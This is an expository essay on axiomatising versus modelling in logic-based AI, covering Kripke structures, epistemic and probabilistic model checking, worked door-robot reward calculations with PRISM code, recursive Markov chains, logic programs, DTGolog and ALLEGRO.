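| Part | rwb | bwr | brw | wrb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ | true | true | false | false |
| K₁w₂ | true | false | false | false |
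| K₂K₁w₂ | false | false | false | false |
| ¬K₂K₁w₂ | true | true | true | true |

In the second row, K₁w₂ is true at rwb because player 1 has no link left from there to any other world. It is false at bwr because he has a link from there to brw, where player 2 has red. In the third row, K₂K₁w₂ is false at rwb because player 2 has a link from there to bwr, where K₁w₂ is false. So at rwb player 1 knows player 2's card, but she doesn't know that he does, because as far as she can tell, he may hold the blue card and not know hers.

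The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the structure multiplied by the length of the sentence. It always finishes on a finite structure, but no general procedure exists for infinite ones. It also relies on the first row being easy to fill in, and this may be very hard if the worlds are chess positions and the shortest part of the sentence is "White can win from this position".

### What the players do not know

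An axiomatic description of the game might begin with the rules: each player has exactly one card, no two players have the same card, each player knows their own card, and all of this is common knowledge. We add that the deal is rwb. These axioms don't imply that player 2 is ignorant of player 1's card, although they may seem to. They are all true in a structure whose only world is rwb, with a link from that world to itself for each player, and in that structure every player knows the entire deal. By soundness, the axioms don't prove that anybody is ignorant of anything.

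The axioms therefore have to state what the players don't know as well as what they do. For example, they could include the statement that it is common knowledge that each player considers both ways of dealing the other two cards possible. Van Benthem cites a general result due to Jon Barwise and Lawrence Moss. For each world in a finite Kripke structure, there is a single sentence, which may mention common knowledge, that describes the world completely. Any world in another structure where the sentence is true agrees with the original world on every sentence about knowledge. He concludes that neither the structure nor the sentence is more fundamental. In practice, someone writing axioms for the card game can forget to include the players' ignorance, whereas a modeller who draws all six deals and links them by the cards in each hand has already described it.

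The muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and colleagues work through in their book, illustrates this advantage. In a group of children, k have muddy foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but their own. Their father says that at least one child has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own is muddy. If the children reason perfectly and answer truthfully and simultaneously, they all say "No" the first k − 1 times, and the muddy ones say "Yes" the next time.

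With three children there are eight worlds, which we can place at the corners of a cube. We write 101 for the world where only children 1 and 3 are muddy. Each edge joins two worlds that differ only on one child's forehead, which that child cannot tell apart. If 101 is the actual world, everyone can already see that somebody is muddy, but they still learn something from the father's statement. Child 1 considers 001 possible, and at 001 child 3 would consider 000 possible. The statement removes 000, so if child 3 were the only muddy child, he would now know it. When all the children answer "No" to the first question, the worlds with exactly one muddy child are removed too. Child 1 can now rule out 001 and child 3 can rule out 100, so both answer "Yes" to the second question.

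The cube depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss. Its links run only along the edges because it is common knowledge that all the children can see. If it were common knowledge that child 1 was blind, he could not tell any two corners apart, and the model would need many more links for him. If there were some doubt about his sight, each world would also have to record whether he could see. Fagin and colleagues therefore advise putting everything relevant into the model, which is sound advice but gives no method for finding out what is relevant.

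They also acknowledge that an agent in a Kripke structure knows every logical consequence of what it knows, whatever links we choose. If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then ψ is true at every world it considers possible, so it also knows ψ. This is an idealisation, since a real child might have all the information needed to deduce that he is muddy and still fail to do so. With a list of formulas, we can avoid the idealisation by counting as known only what a limited prover finds in the time available.

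### A knowledge base as part of a system

A card player's hand determines their links. An agent that stores information needs some other source for its links, and Fagin, Halpern and Vardi had supplied one in 1986 in *What Can Machines Know?*. They described a system by its possible runs, which are complete histories. At each time in a run, the system has a global state, consisting of the state of the environment and a local state for each component. A component knows a fact in a given global state if the fact is true in every global state of the system in which the component has the same local state. The description of the system therefore determines the links, so the modeller doesn't have to draw them by hand.

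In their 1994 paper, Fagin and colleagues applied this kind of model to knowledge bases, which they treated as multi-agent systems, and reported that the approach had significant advantages. The robot at the door illustrates one advantage, which follows from the 1986 definition. Suppose the robot's knowledge base receives a sensor report of "open" or "closed" at each step, its local state is the list of reports so far, and the latest report is "open". On the standard approach, the robot knows that the door is open because the formula is in its list. In the model, the same list may or may not give the robot this knowledge, depending on the sensor. If the sensor never errs, the door is open in every global state with that list, so the robot knows it is open. If the sensor sometimes jams, in some run the robot has the same list while the door is closed, so it doesn't know.

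In a subtler example from the 1986 paper, Alice and Bob are two robots and p is some fact. Alice doesn't know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, Bob doesn't know that it is. This is consistent with the standard axioms for knowledge, which include the principles that whatever an agent knows is true, that an agent knows what it knows, and that it knows what it doesn't know. Whether it can really happen depends on p and on the robots.

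Let p be "it is raining in San Francisco", and suppose the robots observe the weather, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. If p were false, neither robot would know that it was false. Bob could then send "I don't know p", and Alice would conclude that p is false. But two robots with no information that it is dry can't discover this just by talking to each other. So p must be true, and since Alice can reason the same way, she must know it. This contradicts the assumption that she doesn't know, so the situation is impossible.

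Now let p be "the line between Alice and Bob is working". Alice sends "Hello" over the working line, and Bob receives it. Bob knows p, but Alice doesn't know whether her message arrived. If the line had been down, Bob couldn't have told whether it had failed or Alice had simply sent nothing. This situation was impossible with the weather, but the earlier argument fails here because Bob's message "I don't know p" could never reach Alice over a broken line.

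By modelling the system, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi saw where the standard axioms were too weak, and they then found the extra axioms that certain kinds of system need. But they stressed that this notion of knowledge is external. A designer can use it to reason about the system, but a component cannot use it to answer questions. The manifesto's approach therefore suits someone analysing a robot better than the robot itself, which has only its list of reports and would need the designer's model to work out how far to trust them.

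### Model checkers for knowledge

The manifesto had little practical effect at first. Lomuscio and Penczek (2015) write in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* that attempts to verify systems by proving theorems about what their components know had attracted little attention, partly because the logics are so computationally demanding. Model checking for logics of time began to grow rapidly in the early 1990s. The first work Lomuscio and Penczek know of that extended it to knowledge in multi-agent systems is by Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov and dates from 1999, the year of McAllester's paper.

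Software followed within a few years. Peter Gammie developed the first version of the model checker MCK, released in 2003. According to UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014), this version already offered several definitions of knowledge. An agent's knowledge can be based on its current observation alone, on that observation and a clock, or on everything it has observed so far. If pushes never fail three times in a row, the robot at the door knows that the next push will work if it remembers that the last two failed. Without a memory, it can't tell this closed door from one that has just swung shut, even if it has a clock.

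MCMAS, another model checker, takes a program that lists each agent's variables, its actions, the conditions under which it takes them and the way its state changes. It computes which global states the system can reach, then applies a version of the labelling procedure to whole sets of states. To find where Kᵢφ is true, it collects the states where φ is false and adds every state linked to one of them for agent i. Kᵢφ is true in all the other states. MCMAS stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no functions. Lomuscio and Penczek report that people have used MCMAS to verify web services, security protocols, fault diagnosis and the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent.

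One of their two example scenarios is the dining cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum published in 1988. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid for their dinner. They want to find out which, without identifying the payer if it was one of them. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but one who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid, and an even number means that the NSA did.

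The protocol has to guarantee that if the number is odd, a cryptographer who didn't pay knows that one of the other two did, but doesn't know which. Cryptographer 1 can't see the coin that the other two share. If we turn that coin over and also swap which of the two paid, all the announcements stay the same. Every world in which cryptographer 2 paid therefore has a link for cryptographer 1 to a world in which cryptographer 3 did, so cryptographer 1 can't tell which of them paid. This part of the guarantee is a statement of ignorance, of the kind that the rules of the card game did not entail. Security protocols have many such requirements, which helps explain why they have been a good subject for these tools.

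With three cryptographers there are only 32 combinations of coins and payers, but the number grows exponentially as more join. Lomuscio and Penczek put the practical limit for MCMAS at around 10^12 reachable states, depending on the example. There are already more ways than that to deal fifteen different cards to fifteen players, one each.

Later work has concentrated on more compact descriptions and on changing information. Gattinger (2015) presented SMCDEL, a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic, which covers updates such as the question and answer in the card game. SMCDEL translates sentences about knowledge into yes-or-no functions. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) covers families of systems that vary in size. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) still reports that Kripke structures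 scale badly because they list every possible situation, and it compares more compact substitutes. These substitutes save space but can make checking harder.

### What "natural" could mean

McAllester's claim that modelling is more natural than axiomatising is hard to assess until we say what would count against it. If "natural" describes what practitioners do when they are free to choose, his examples are good evidence, and so is the later success of model checkers for knowledge. But most of this evidence comes from areas where a model is easy to obtain. The designers of a chip or a protocol have already specified how it should work, and the checker can start from that specification. Nobody has written one for McCarthy's shop clerk. Practice would support McAllester's general claim better if people also preferred models for things that nobody designed. His Bayesian networks and MDPs provide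 some evidence of this, though their users still have to obtain the probabilities.

"Natural" could also refer to how little an author has to spell out. In this sense, the case for models is fairly strong. In a simulation program for the door, a failed push leaves the door closed because no instruction changes the variable that records its position, so the programmer never faces the frame problem. Listing the six deals describes the players' ignorance just as easily. We could test this reading by describing the same scenarios in both ways and counting how often each author leaves out something that matters. The drawback is that the program relies on an unstated assumption that nothing else moves the door. A gust of wind would make both the program and Reiter's axiom wrong, but the axiom makes the assumption explicit.

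Finally, people may simply find models easier to think with. Van Benthem reports that most students can draw structures like the six deals after a little training, and that audiences without any logic accept the deals as the obvious possibilities. Formal proofs are less inviting. Fagin and colleagues take six lines to prove that an agent who knows "p and q" also knows p, and remark that this is tedious. These impressions deserve some weight because they come from experienced teachers, but the teachers are all logicians describing examples they chose themselves. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same unfamiliar scenarios, asking one for axioms and the other for a model, and comparing their mistakes.

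Modellers would probably do badly on some ordinary scenarios, such as van Benthem's example of email. A message to one person works like a public announcement in a group of two, and copying in others openly makes the group larger, so in both cases we can delete worlds as we did with the cards. A blind copy is much harder to model because some recipients don't know that others have received the message, so deleting worlds is no longer enough. How to model such private announcements systematically was a long-standing problem, which logicians solved only in the second half of the 1990s. Yet anyone who has used the bcc field can state the basic facts in two sentences, "Carol got the message too" and "Bob doesn't know that she did."

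## Scoring a robot program inside a modelled world

The model checkers for knowledge give yes-or-no answers about a system. A probabilistic world model also makes it possible to score a robot's program. McAllester's algorithm takes two programs in high-level languages, one for the robot's controller and one for the world, and computes such a score, the exact long-run average reward. This supports his case by showing that modellers, like users of Golog, can analyse whole programs.

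If the controller and the world together have finitely many states, a standard method gives the answer, though McAllester may have used a different one. The finite calculation was not new in 1999, since *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems* (de Alfaro, 1998) had already dealt with long-run averages in finite Markov decision processes.

### Balance equations

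We start with the plain door controller, "push if closed, pass if open". Let c be the share of time steps at which the door is closed in the long run, and o the share at which it is open. The door has to open as often as it shuts, give or take one. It opens at 0.8c of all steps and shuts at 0.5o of them, so:

0.8c = 0.5o

c + o = 1

These are called balance equations. Their solution is o = 0.8/1.3 = 8/13 and c = 5/13. The robot earns 1 at every open step and nothing at the others, so its long-run average reward is 8/13, or about 0.615 per step.

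We can check this by following one cycle of the door. On average, the robot needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 pushes to open the door, then passes through 1/0.5 = 2 times before it shuts. The robot therefore earns a reward of 2 every 3.25 steps, or 8/13 per step, as before. The axioms for the same door guaranteed only 1/4.

### Adding the controller's memory

The plain controller needs no memory, because its action depends only on the door's position. If the robot instead counts failed pushes, waits for one step after two of them, and then resets the count to zero, we need to know both the count and the door's position to predict its next action.

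In the standard construction, each state combines a world state with the controller's memory contents and program counter, which records the next instruction to carry out. Together, these determine the next action, and the world model gives the probabilities of what follows. The combined states therefore form a Markov chain, called the product of the controller and the world.

The waiting robot goes through the same short loop at every step, so we can leave out its program counter. Two door positions and three possible counts make six combinations. Only four of them can occur, because the robot resets its count when the door opens:

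| Present state | Action | Next state | Reward | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no failures | Push | Open (0.8) or closed, one failure (0.2) | 0 | 1 |
| Closed, one failure | Push | Open (0.8) or closed, two failures (0.2) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Closed, two failures | Wait | Closed, no failures (1) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Open | Pass | Open (0.5) or closed, no failures (0.5) | 1 | 1.92 |

The last column gives the solution to the balance equations, with the frequency of the top state set to 1. A fifth of the visits to that state lead to one failure, and a fifth of those lead to a second. The door opens 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96 times per visit to the top state and stays open for two steps on average, so it is open for 1.92 steps per visit. The frequencies add up to 3.16, so the long-run average reward is 1.92/3.16, or about 0.608.

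Waiting lowers the score slightly, and would do so even if it guaranteed that the next push would work. After two failures, the plain controller needs 1.25 more steps on average to open the door, whereas the waiting robot would need two, the wait and the push.

The two scores differ by less than 0.008. If we estimated them by simulating each robot for 1,000 steps, each estimate would typically be off by about 0.01, and we would often rank the controllers in the wrong order. An exact calculation avoids this problem.

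The guarantee we can prove from the axioms changes much more. Axiom A1 applies only to three pushes in successive steps, and the waiting robot never makes three in a row. A1 and A2 therefore allow a log in which the door stays closed forever, so the guaranteed average falls from 1/4 to 0. If we add a waiting action that changes nothing to the situation calculus version, the number of failed pushes since the last success stays at two during the wait, so the next push has to work. The longest round then takes five steps, and the guarantee is 1/5. Both sets of axioms gave a guarantee of 1/4 for the plain controller.

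### PRISM and Storm

Nobody has to work out the product by hand. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, builds the Markov chain from a short program. The waiting robot and its door take three commands:

```
dtmc
module robot_and_door
  open  : bool init false;
  fails : [0..2] init 0;
  [] !open & fails<2 -> 0.8:(open'=true)&(fails'=0) + 0.2:(fails'=fails+1);
  [] !open & fails=2 -> (fails'=0);
  [] open -> 0.5:(open'=false) + 0.5:true;
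endmodule
```

The keyword "dtmc" stands for discrete-time Markov chain. Each command consists of a condition, an arrow and the possible outcomes with their probabilities. A prime marks the new value of a variable. The final command omits "fails" because a variable in PRISM keeps its value unless an update changes it.

If we attach a reward of 1 to the open states and ask for the long-run average, PRISM returns about 0.608. It can also compute the probability of reaching a given state, with or without a time limit, and check whether, for example, the probability of a failure within ten time units is below 0.01. Storm, a newer model checker from RWTH Aachen University, accepts models in PRISM's language and also computes long-run averages. Both tools normally use floating-point arithmetic, so they print a decimal instead of the exact fraction, 48/79.

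PRISM's variables normally have a finite range, like "fails" above. It accepts unbounded integers if the model can still reach only finitely many states, or if the user chooses a method that doesn't explore every state, such as estimating the answer from simulated runs. Programs in most high-level languages can use unlimited memory, so methods that explore every state don't cover them.

### Runs with different averages

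The door's chain always settles into the same pattern, but other chains can settle into one of several. A closed class is a set of states that can all be reached from one another and that the chain never leaves once it enters. Suppose the robot's first push breaks the handle with probability 0.25, after which the door never opens, and that a handle that survives this push never breaks. The chain then has two closed classes, one for the broken door and one for the working door.

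The balance equations for the whole chain no longer have a unique solution, so we solve them for each class separately. The long-run average is 8/13 if the door works and 0 if it is broken. We then weight each average by the probability of ending up in that class, which in larger chains we find by solving another set of linear equations. The expected long-run average is 0.75 × 8/13 = 6/13, or about 0.462.

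Each robot earns either 8/13 per step or nothing, so no single robot earns 0.462. A designer will usually want to see both values and their probabilities. Brázdil, Esparza and colleagues (2012) note in *Analyzing probabilistic pushdown automata* that for a finite chain we can compute all of these in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the chain's size.

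Whatever happens before the chain enters a closed class has no effect on the average. If every push could break the handle, however rarely, the broken door would be the only closed class and the score would be 0, even for a robot that worked well for years. A long-run average is therefore a poor measure of a machine that will eventually wear out.

An average can also hide variation within a run. In *Analysis and Prediction of the Long-Run Behavior of Probabilistic Sequential Programs*, Brázdil, Esparza and Kučera divide a run into services, such as the requests that a web server handles. They compute the average reward per service, the average deviation of these rewards from a chosen value, and the share of services whose reward falls within given bounds. If we count each opening of the door as a service, the plain controller needs 1.25 pushes on average, but 4% of openings take more than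 two.

### Procedures that call themselves

Most high-level languages allow recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. Suppose a robot has a procedure for unpacking a box. With probability 0.6 the box contains two more boxes, and the procedure calls itself once for each of them. Otherwise the box is empty and the procedure returns.

The product construction must now track every call that has not yet returned. The number of such calls has no limit, so the chain has infinitely many states and we can't simply list its balance equations and solve them. Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations*, model such programs as recursive Markov chains, collections of finite chains that can call one another. Their method uses finitely many unknowns, which describe what happens between the start of a call and its return.

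For the boxes we need only one unknown, the probability x that the robot ever finishes unpacking a box. It finishes if the box is empty, or if there are two boxes inside and it finishes both:

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = 2/3, and the correct one is 2/3. The probability that the robot finishes and finds at most n layers of boxes is 0.4 for n = 1, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.496 for n = 2, and about 0.548 for n = 3. Each value comes from putting the previous one into the right-hand side of the equation. If the previous value is below 2/3, the next is below 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 2/3, so the sequence can never pass 2/3. The same reasoning applies to programs with many procedures. *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial systems* (2013) explains that the termination probabilities are always the least non-negative solution of the equations.

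If we replace 0.6 with another probability q, the two solutions are 1 and (1 − q)/q. The robot is certain to finish if q is at most 0.5, because the smaller solution is then 1. At q = 0.6 it has a one-in-three chance of never finishing, although the program can take the same steps. In a finite chain, however, whether we are certain to reach a state depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

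Recursion can also make the exact answer irrational, whereas a finite chain whose probabilities are fractions has a long-run average that is a fraction too. For example, if a procedure returns with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself three times, the probability x that it eventually finishes is the least non-negative solution of x = 1/2 + x³/2, which is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. For many larger programs there is no such formula.

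We can still find out whether the answer is above or below any given fraction. Brázdil and colleagues do this by writing a first-order sentence about the real numbers, such as "the equations have a solution between 0 and 1 in which x is at most 0.62". Alfred Tarski had found a procedure that decides whether any such sentence is true. The analysis of a world model here ends with checking a logical sentence in a single, though infinite, structure, the real numbers.

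Tarski's procedure is too slow for most practical purposes, so programs usually approximate the solution. Repeated substitution, which produced 0.4, 0.496 and 0.548 above, can also be very slow. At q = 0.5, it needs about 2,000 rounds to come within 0.001 of the answer. Newton's method, which replaces the curve with its tangent, halves the error each round in this example and needs only ten rounds.

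### Average reward with recursion

We can now score a robot that alternates between passing through an always-open door and unpacking a box with everything inside it. Passing through the door takes one step and earns a reward of 1, while unpacking each box takes one step and earns nothing. If each box contains two more boxes with probability 0.3 and none otherwise, the expected number m of boxes in each round satisfies m = 1 + 0.3 × 2m, so m = 2.5. The robot therefore earns 1 every 3.5 steps on average, and its long-run average reward per step is 1/3.5 = 2/7, or about 0.286.

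The general method, which Brázdil and colleagues explain in their survey, similarly replaces each call that returns with its expected length and expected reward. The parts of the program that run forever then form a finite chain, whose balance equations we can solve as before. We then divide the chain's average reward per transition by its average number of steps per transition.

At q = 0.6 the robot eventually starts a box that it never finishes, so its average is 0. At q = 0.5 it finishes every box and returns to the door infinitely often, but its average is still 0. The expected number of boxes is then infinite, so the equation for m, which becomes m = 1 + m, has no finite solution. If the robot also earned a reward for each box, the expected reward per round would be infinite too, and the division would be meaningless. Brázdil and colleagues reported in 2012 that nobody had analysed such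 cases in detail.

No algorithm can compute the average for every program in an unrestricted language. For example, a controller could run an arbitrary computation, earning nothing until it finishes and 1 at every step afterwards. Its long-run average is 1 if the computation finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell these cases apart in general. Some restricted languages are still too powerful for such an algorithm to exist. *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs* (2018) studies recursive programs whose procedures can take other procedures as inputs. No general algorithm can compute the exact probability that these programs terminate.

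An exact algorithm like McAllester's therefore has to limit the language, though the limits need not be severe. *Effective Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Programs* (1997), which he wrote with Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, gives an exact algorithm for conditional probabilities in a language with random choices, structured data and recursion.

### Finding a better controller

McAllester's algorithm scores an existing controller. It can show that the plain door controller is better than the waiting one, but not whether a third controller would beat both.

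No controller for the door can average more than 8/13 per step in the long run, however much memory it has. Suppose we value an open door at 10/13 more than a closed one, and count any gain or loss of this value along with the reward. Pushing a closed door then has an expected gain of 0.8 × 10/13 = 8/13, going through an open door has an expected gain of 1 − 0.5 × 10/13 = 8/13, and waiting gains nothing. No action therefore has an expected gain of more than 8/13. The value we gave the open door can never add more than 10/13 to the total, so it doesn't affect the long-run average.

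Software can search for good controllers as well as score them. Given an MDP, PRISM can generate a controller that optimises a stated property, such as the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. Other methods learn a controller by trial and error, without a world model. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies this approach to goals stated in a formal language that describes endless runs.

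Scoring and searching differ most when the robot sees the world only partly. Suppose that its camera misreads the door at one step in ten, and that pushing an open door or walking into a closed one has no effect. The robot then wastes a tenth of its steps, and its average falls to 0.9 × 8/13, about 0.554. Scoring any finite controller in a finite POMDP is no harder in principle, since we only have to add the observations to the product. But *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* shows that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some controller achieves a given average reward.

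## The case for using both

Axioms and models overlap as ways of describing a world. Some sets of sentences single out one structure, or come close to it, and checking a structure can be a form of proof. Researchers have also built systems whose axioms define a probabilistic world model, so one description can support both proofs and scores.

### One sentence for a whole structure

Axioms usually allow many structures, but these may not differ in any way that matters. Suppose A can see whether the door is open, Q cannot, and both facts are common knowledge. We can draw this as two worlds, open and closed, with a link for Q between them (and the usual link from each world to itself for each agent). We could also draw the open world twice and link the two copies for both agents, without changing what anybody knows.

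The notion of bisimulation, which van Benthem uses to compare structures, makes this precise. A bisimulation pairs worlds of one structure with worlds of another. Whenever it pairs w with v:

- the same basic facts hold at w and at v;
- if an agent has a link from w to w′, the same agent has a link from v to some v′ that is paired with w′;
- the previous condition also holds with the two structures swapped.

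In our example, we pair both copies of the open world with the single open world, and closed worlds with closed worlds. In finite structures, a bisimulation pairs two worlds exactly when the same sentences about knowledge are true at both. We therefore cannot distinguish the two drawings with any such sentence.

A sentence can still describe everything the drawings have in common. Let p be "the door is open", and let C mean that something is common knowledge between A and Q. Van Benthem's example is:

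p ∧ C[(K_A p ∨ K_A ¬p) ∧ ¬K_Q p ∧ ¬K_Q ¬p]

In any structure where this is true at some world, we can pair every world reachable from there by following links with one of the two worlds in our drawing. Those where the door is open go with our open world, and the rest go with our closed world. A knows the door's position, so A's links always lead to worlds where it is the same, while Q doesn't know it and so always has links to worlds of both kinds. The two worlds in our drawing have exactly these links, so the pairing is a bisimulation.

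This is a small case of the Barwise and Moss result on which van Benthem based his view that neither level is more fundamental. As an axiom, the sentence settles every question about what A and Q know. So axioms can be as definite as a model for finite Kripke structures.

However, they are definite only relative to a language. Suppose neither of two robots can see the door. Robot 1 sees a coin toss. Robot 2 sees a lamp that is lit if the coin shows heads and the door is open, or if it shows tails and the door is closed. If our language has no words for the coin and the lamp, this four-world structure is bisimilar to a two-world structure in which neither robot has any information. Yet in the four-world structure the robots could work out the door's position by pooling what they have seen. Van Benthem notes that this "distributed knowledge" requires a finer comparison than bisimulation. For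 infinite structures, the describing sentence may also have to be infinitely long.

The sentence is also harder to get right than the drawing because, as in the card game, its author has to remember to say what the agents do not know.

### Axioms with a least model

A definite logic program is a list of rules of the form "this holds if those hold", without negation. A rule with no conditions is simply a fact. Heath and Miller (2018), in *A proof theory for model checking*, use a program like this one about a graph with four nodes, a, b, c and d:

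```
step(a, b).   step(c, b).   step(b, c).
path(X, Z) :- step(X, Z).
path(X, Z) :- step(X, Y), path(Y, Z).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", a comma between two conditions means "and", and capital letters are variables. Every rule is an ordinary first-order axiom. The last one, for example, is ∀x∀y∀z [(Step(x, y) ∧ Path(y, z)) → Path(x, z)].

We can build a structure from these rules by adding only what they require. The second line turns the three steps into paths from a to b, b to c and c to b. The third line then adds paths from a to c, b to b and c to c. Applying the rules again adds nothing. This structure satisfies the axioms, and every other structure on these four nodes that satisfies them contains at least the same steps and paths. Logicians call this structure the program's least model. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski showed in 1976 that every definite program has one.

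The axioms alone don't entail that there is no path from c to a, because they are also true if there is a path between every two nodes. A programmer who concludes that there is none relies on the convention that nothing holds unless it follows from the rules.

Turning "if" into "if and only if", much as Reiter's successor state axioms do, is not enough to express this convention for this graph. Under the new axioms, there is a path from c to a exactly if there is one from b to a, so both paths could still exist. The method does work for acyclic programs, in which no fact depends on itself in this way. Poole (1998), in *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus, and Conditional Plans*, cites a theorem of Krzysztof Apt and Marc Bezem that such a program has exactly one "stable" model, which the "if and only if" reading describes.

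Under this convention, the three lines are both a set of axioms and instructions for building one object. However, they can no longer leave anything undecided. A definite program can express that a particular door is open, but not that one of two doors is open without specifying which.

### Model checking as proof search

Heath and Miller go further and treat the checking itself as proof. They replace the predicate "path" with an expression for the smallest relation that contains every step and every step followed by a path. To prove that a path exists from a to c, we unfold this definition twice and choose b as the node in between.

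Unfolding can't show that there is no path from c to a, because it goes from c to b and back to c for ever. We need induction instead. Every step from b or c ends at b or c, so by induction every path from b or c does too, and no path leads from c to a. A model checker would find the same set, {b, c}, by exploring the graph from c, and Heath and Miller can turn such results into formal proofs. They treat winning strategies in games similarly.

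Heath and Miller use proof, but they point out that their approach "does not use sets of axioms, i.e., theories". The graph is part of the formula they prove, so the proof applies only to that graph. The difference between modelling and axiomatising therefore can't simply be that modellers evaluate and axiomatisers derive.

By contrast, *Temporal Logic Model Checking as Automated Theorem Proving* (Vakili, 2015) starts from axioms that many systems may satisfy. Vakili calls such a set of axioms a symbolic Kripke structure, where the worlds are a system's states and the links are its possible transitions. Model checking it means checking whether a property holds in every system that satisfies the axioms.

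The obstacle is that first-order logic can't express that one state is reachable from another in some finite number of steps. Vakili's solution is to add a new predicate, Path, with axioms stating that it includes every step and is transitive. We can't add that Path is the smallest such relation, but we don't need to:

1. If b is reachable from a in every system that satisfies the original axioms, then Path(a, b) is true however we interpret Path, so the axioms prove it.
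2. If b is unreachable from a in one of these systems, we can interpret Path there as actual reachability. Path(a, b) is then false, so the axioms don't prove it.

A theorem prover can thus verify reachability even though its language can't express it. The method extends to claims that something can or must eventually happen, such as that the robot will get through the door. Vakili collected these claims in a fragment of CTL, a standard language for branching futures, and proved that no larger fragment reduces to first-order validity. Claims that something never happens, such as that the robot never walks into a closed door, are outside his fragment. To cover all of CTL, he had to add an operator for reachability and assume that the system has finitely many states.

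In his case studies, automatic provers verified properties of infinite systems, sometimes faster than for a finite version of the same system. Here theorem proving checks a property across a whole class of models at once, rather than in a single model as a model checker does.

### Axioms with probabilities

Poole combined the two approaches because a planner that looks for a proof that it will reach its goal never fastens its seat belt. The belt matters only if there is an accident, and the planner either assumes there won't be one or can't prove that it will arrive. To decide whether the belt is worth the trouble, the planner needs probabilities and a value for each outcome.

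Poole's system keeps the situation calculus but expresses all uncertainty as independent random choices by nature. An acyclic logic program then gives the consequences of those choices. For the door, two rules are enough if we consider only pushes:

open(do(push, S)) ← ¬open(S) ∧ works(S)

open(do(push, S)) ← open(S)

Nature makes works(S) true with probability 0.8, independently in each situation. Once we fix all of nature's choices, the program has exactly one stable model, which Poole calls a possible world. This model determines what would be true after any sequence of actions. If the door starts closed, it is open after two pushes in the worlds where the first push works (probability 0.8) and in those where only the second does (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so the probability that it is open is 0.96. A plan's expected utility is its average utility over all the worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

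Each possible world is a structure, like one of the door's logs, and the weighted collection of worlds is a world model, like the Markov chain.

*Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues, 2000) presented DTGolog, which adds probabilities and rewards to Golog so that the axioms define an MDP. We already split the push into pushOK and pushFail, and the axioms allow at most two failures in a row. We now add that a push fails with probability 0.2 when a failure is possible, that the door swings shut with probability 0.5 after the robot passes, and that each passage earns a reward of 1.

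DTGolog has a formula, BestDo, that relates a program to its best policy, that policy's expected value and its probability of success. The interpreter finds these by constructing a proof. Where the program leaves a choice to the robot, the interpreter takes the option with the best result, and where nature chooses, it averages over the outcomes. Our controller leaves the robot no choices, so we only need averages. The expected total reward is:

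| Steps left | Open | Closed, no failures | Closed, one failure | Closed, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.36 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.755 | 2 | 2.02 | 2.15 |

Each row uses the one above it. For example, with four steps left and no failures, the value is 0.8 × 2.15 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 2, so a robot that starts at a closed door has an expected reward of 2 in four steps. The axioms without probabilities already guaranteed it at least 1. The same description therefore gives a precise expected reward and a lower bound that doesn't depend on the probabilities, which is a strong argument for using both.

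Boutilier and colleagues tested DTGolog on a robot that delivered mail in their office building. Their program specified how to make a delivery and left the robot to choose only whom to serve next. For five people and seven locations, the full MDP would have had more than 2.7 billion states, but the interpreter found the best order in about six minutes. Its policy had a 0.88 probability of completing the program. Without the program's restrictions, the search could reach only seven actions ahead, barely enough to serve one person. The restrictions can also rule out the best policy, since this program never lets the robot take mail to two neighbouring offices in one trip.

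### From axioms to a degree of belief

A DTGolog robot always finds out which outcome occurred, but real sensors are less reliable. In 1999 Fahiem Bacchus, Levesque and Halpern, a co-author of the manifesto for model checking, published a logic for robots with noisy sensors and imprecise movements. *ALLEGRO*, by Belle and Levesque, outlines how it works. One axiom gives every initial situation a weight. Further axioms give the likelihood of each action's outcome or sensor reading, and a new situation's weight is the previous situation's weight multiplied by this likelihood. Among the situations the robot can't rule out, its degree of belief in a sentence is the weight of those where the sentence is true, divided by the total weight.

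Suppose our robot pushes a closed door once, which works eight times in ten, and a camera that is wrong one time in ten then reports that the door is open. The situation in which the push worked has weight 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the one in which it failed has weight 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The robot's degree of belief that the door is open is therefore 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. These weights are a numerical version of the links in a Kripke structure, which show only whether the robot considers a world possible.

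ALLEGRO, a programming language from 2015, also handles continuous quantities. Belle and Levesque's main example is a robot facing a wall at an unknown distance h. The axioms state that:

- h is initially between 2 and 12 units, with every value equally likely;
- if the robot tries to move x units forward, the distance it moves is normally distributed around x with standard deviation 1;
- a sonar reading is normally distributed around h with standard deviation 4.

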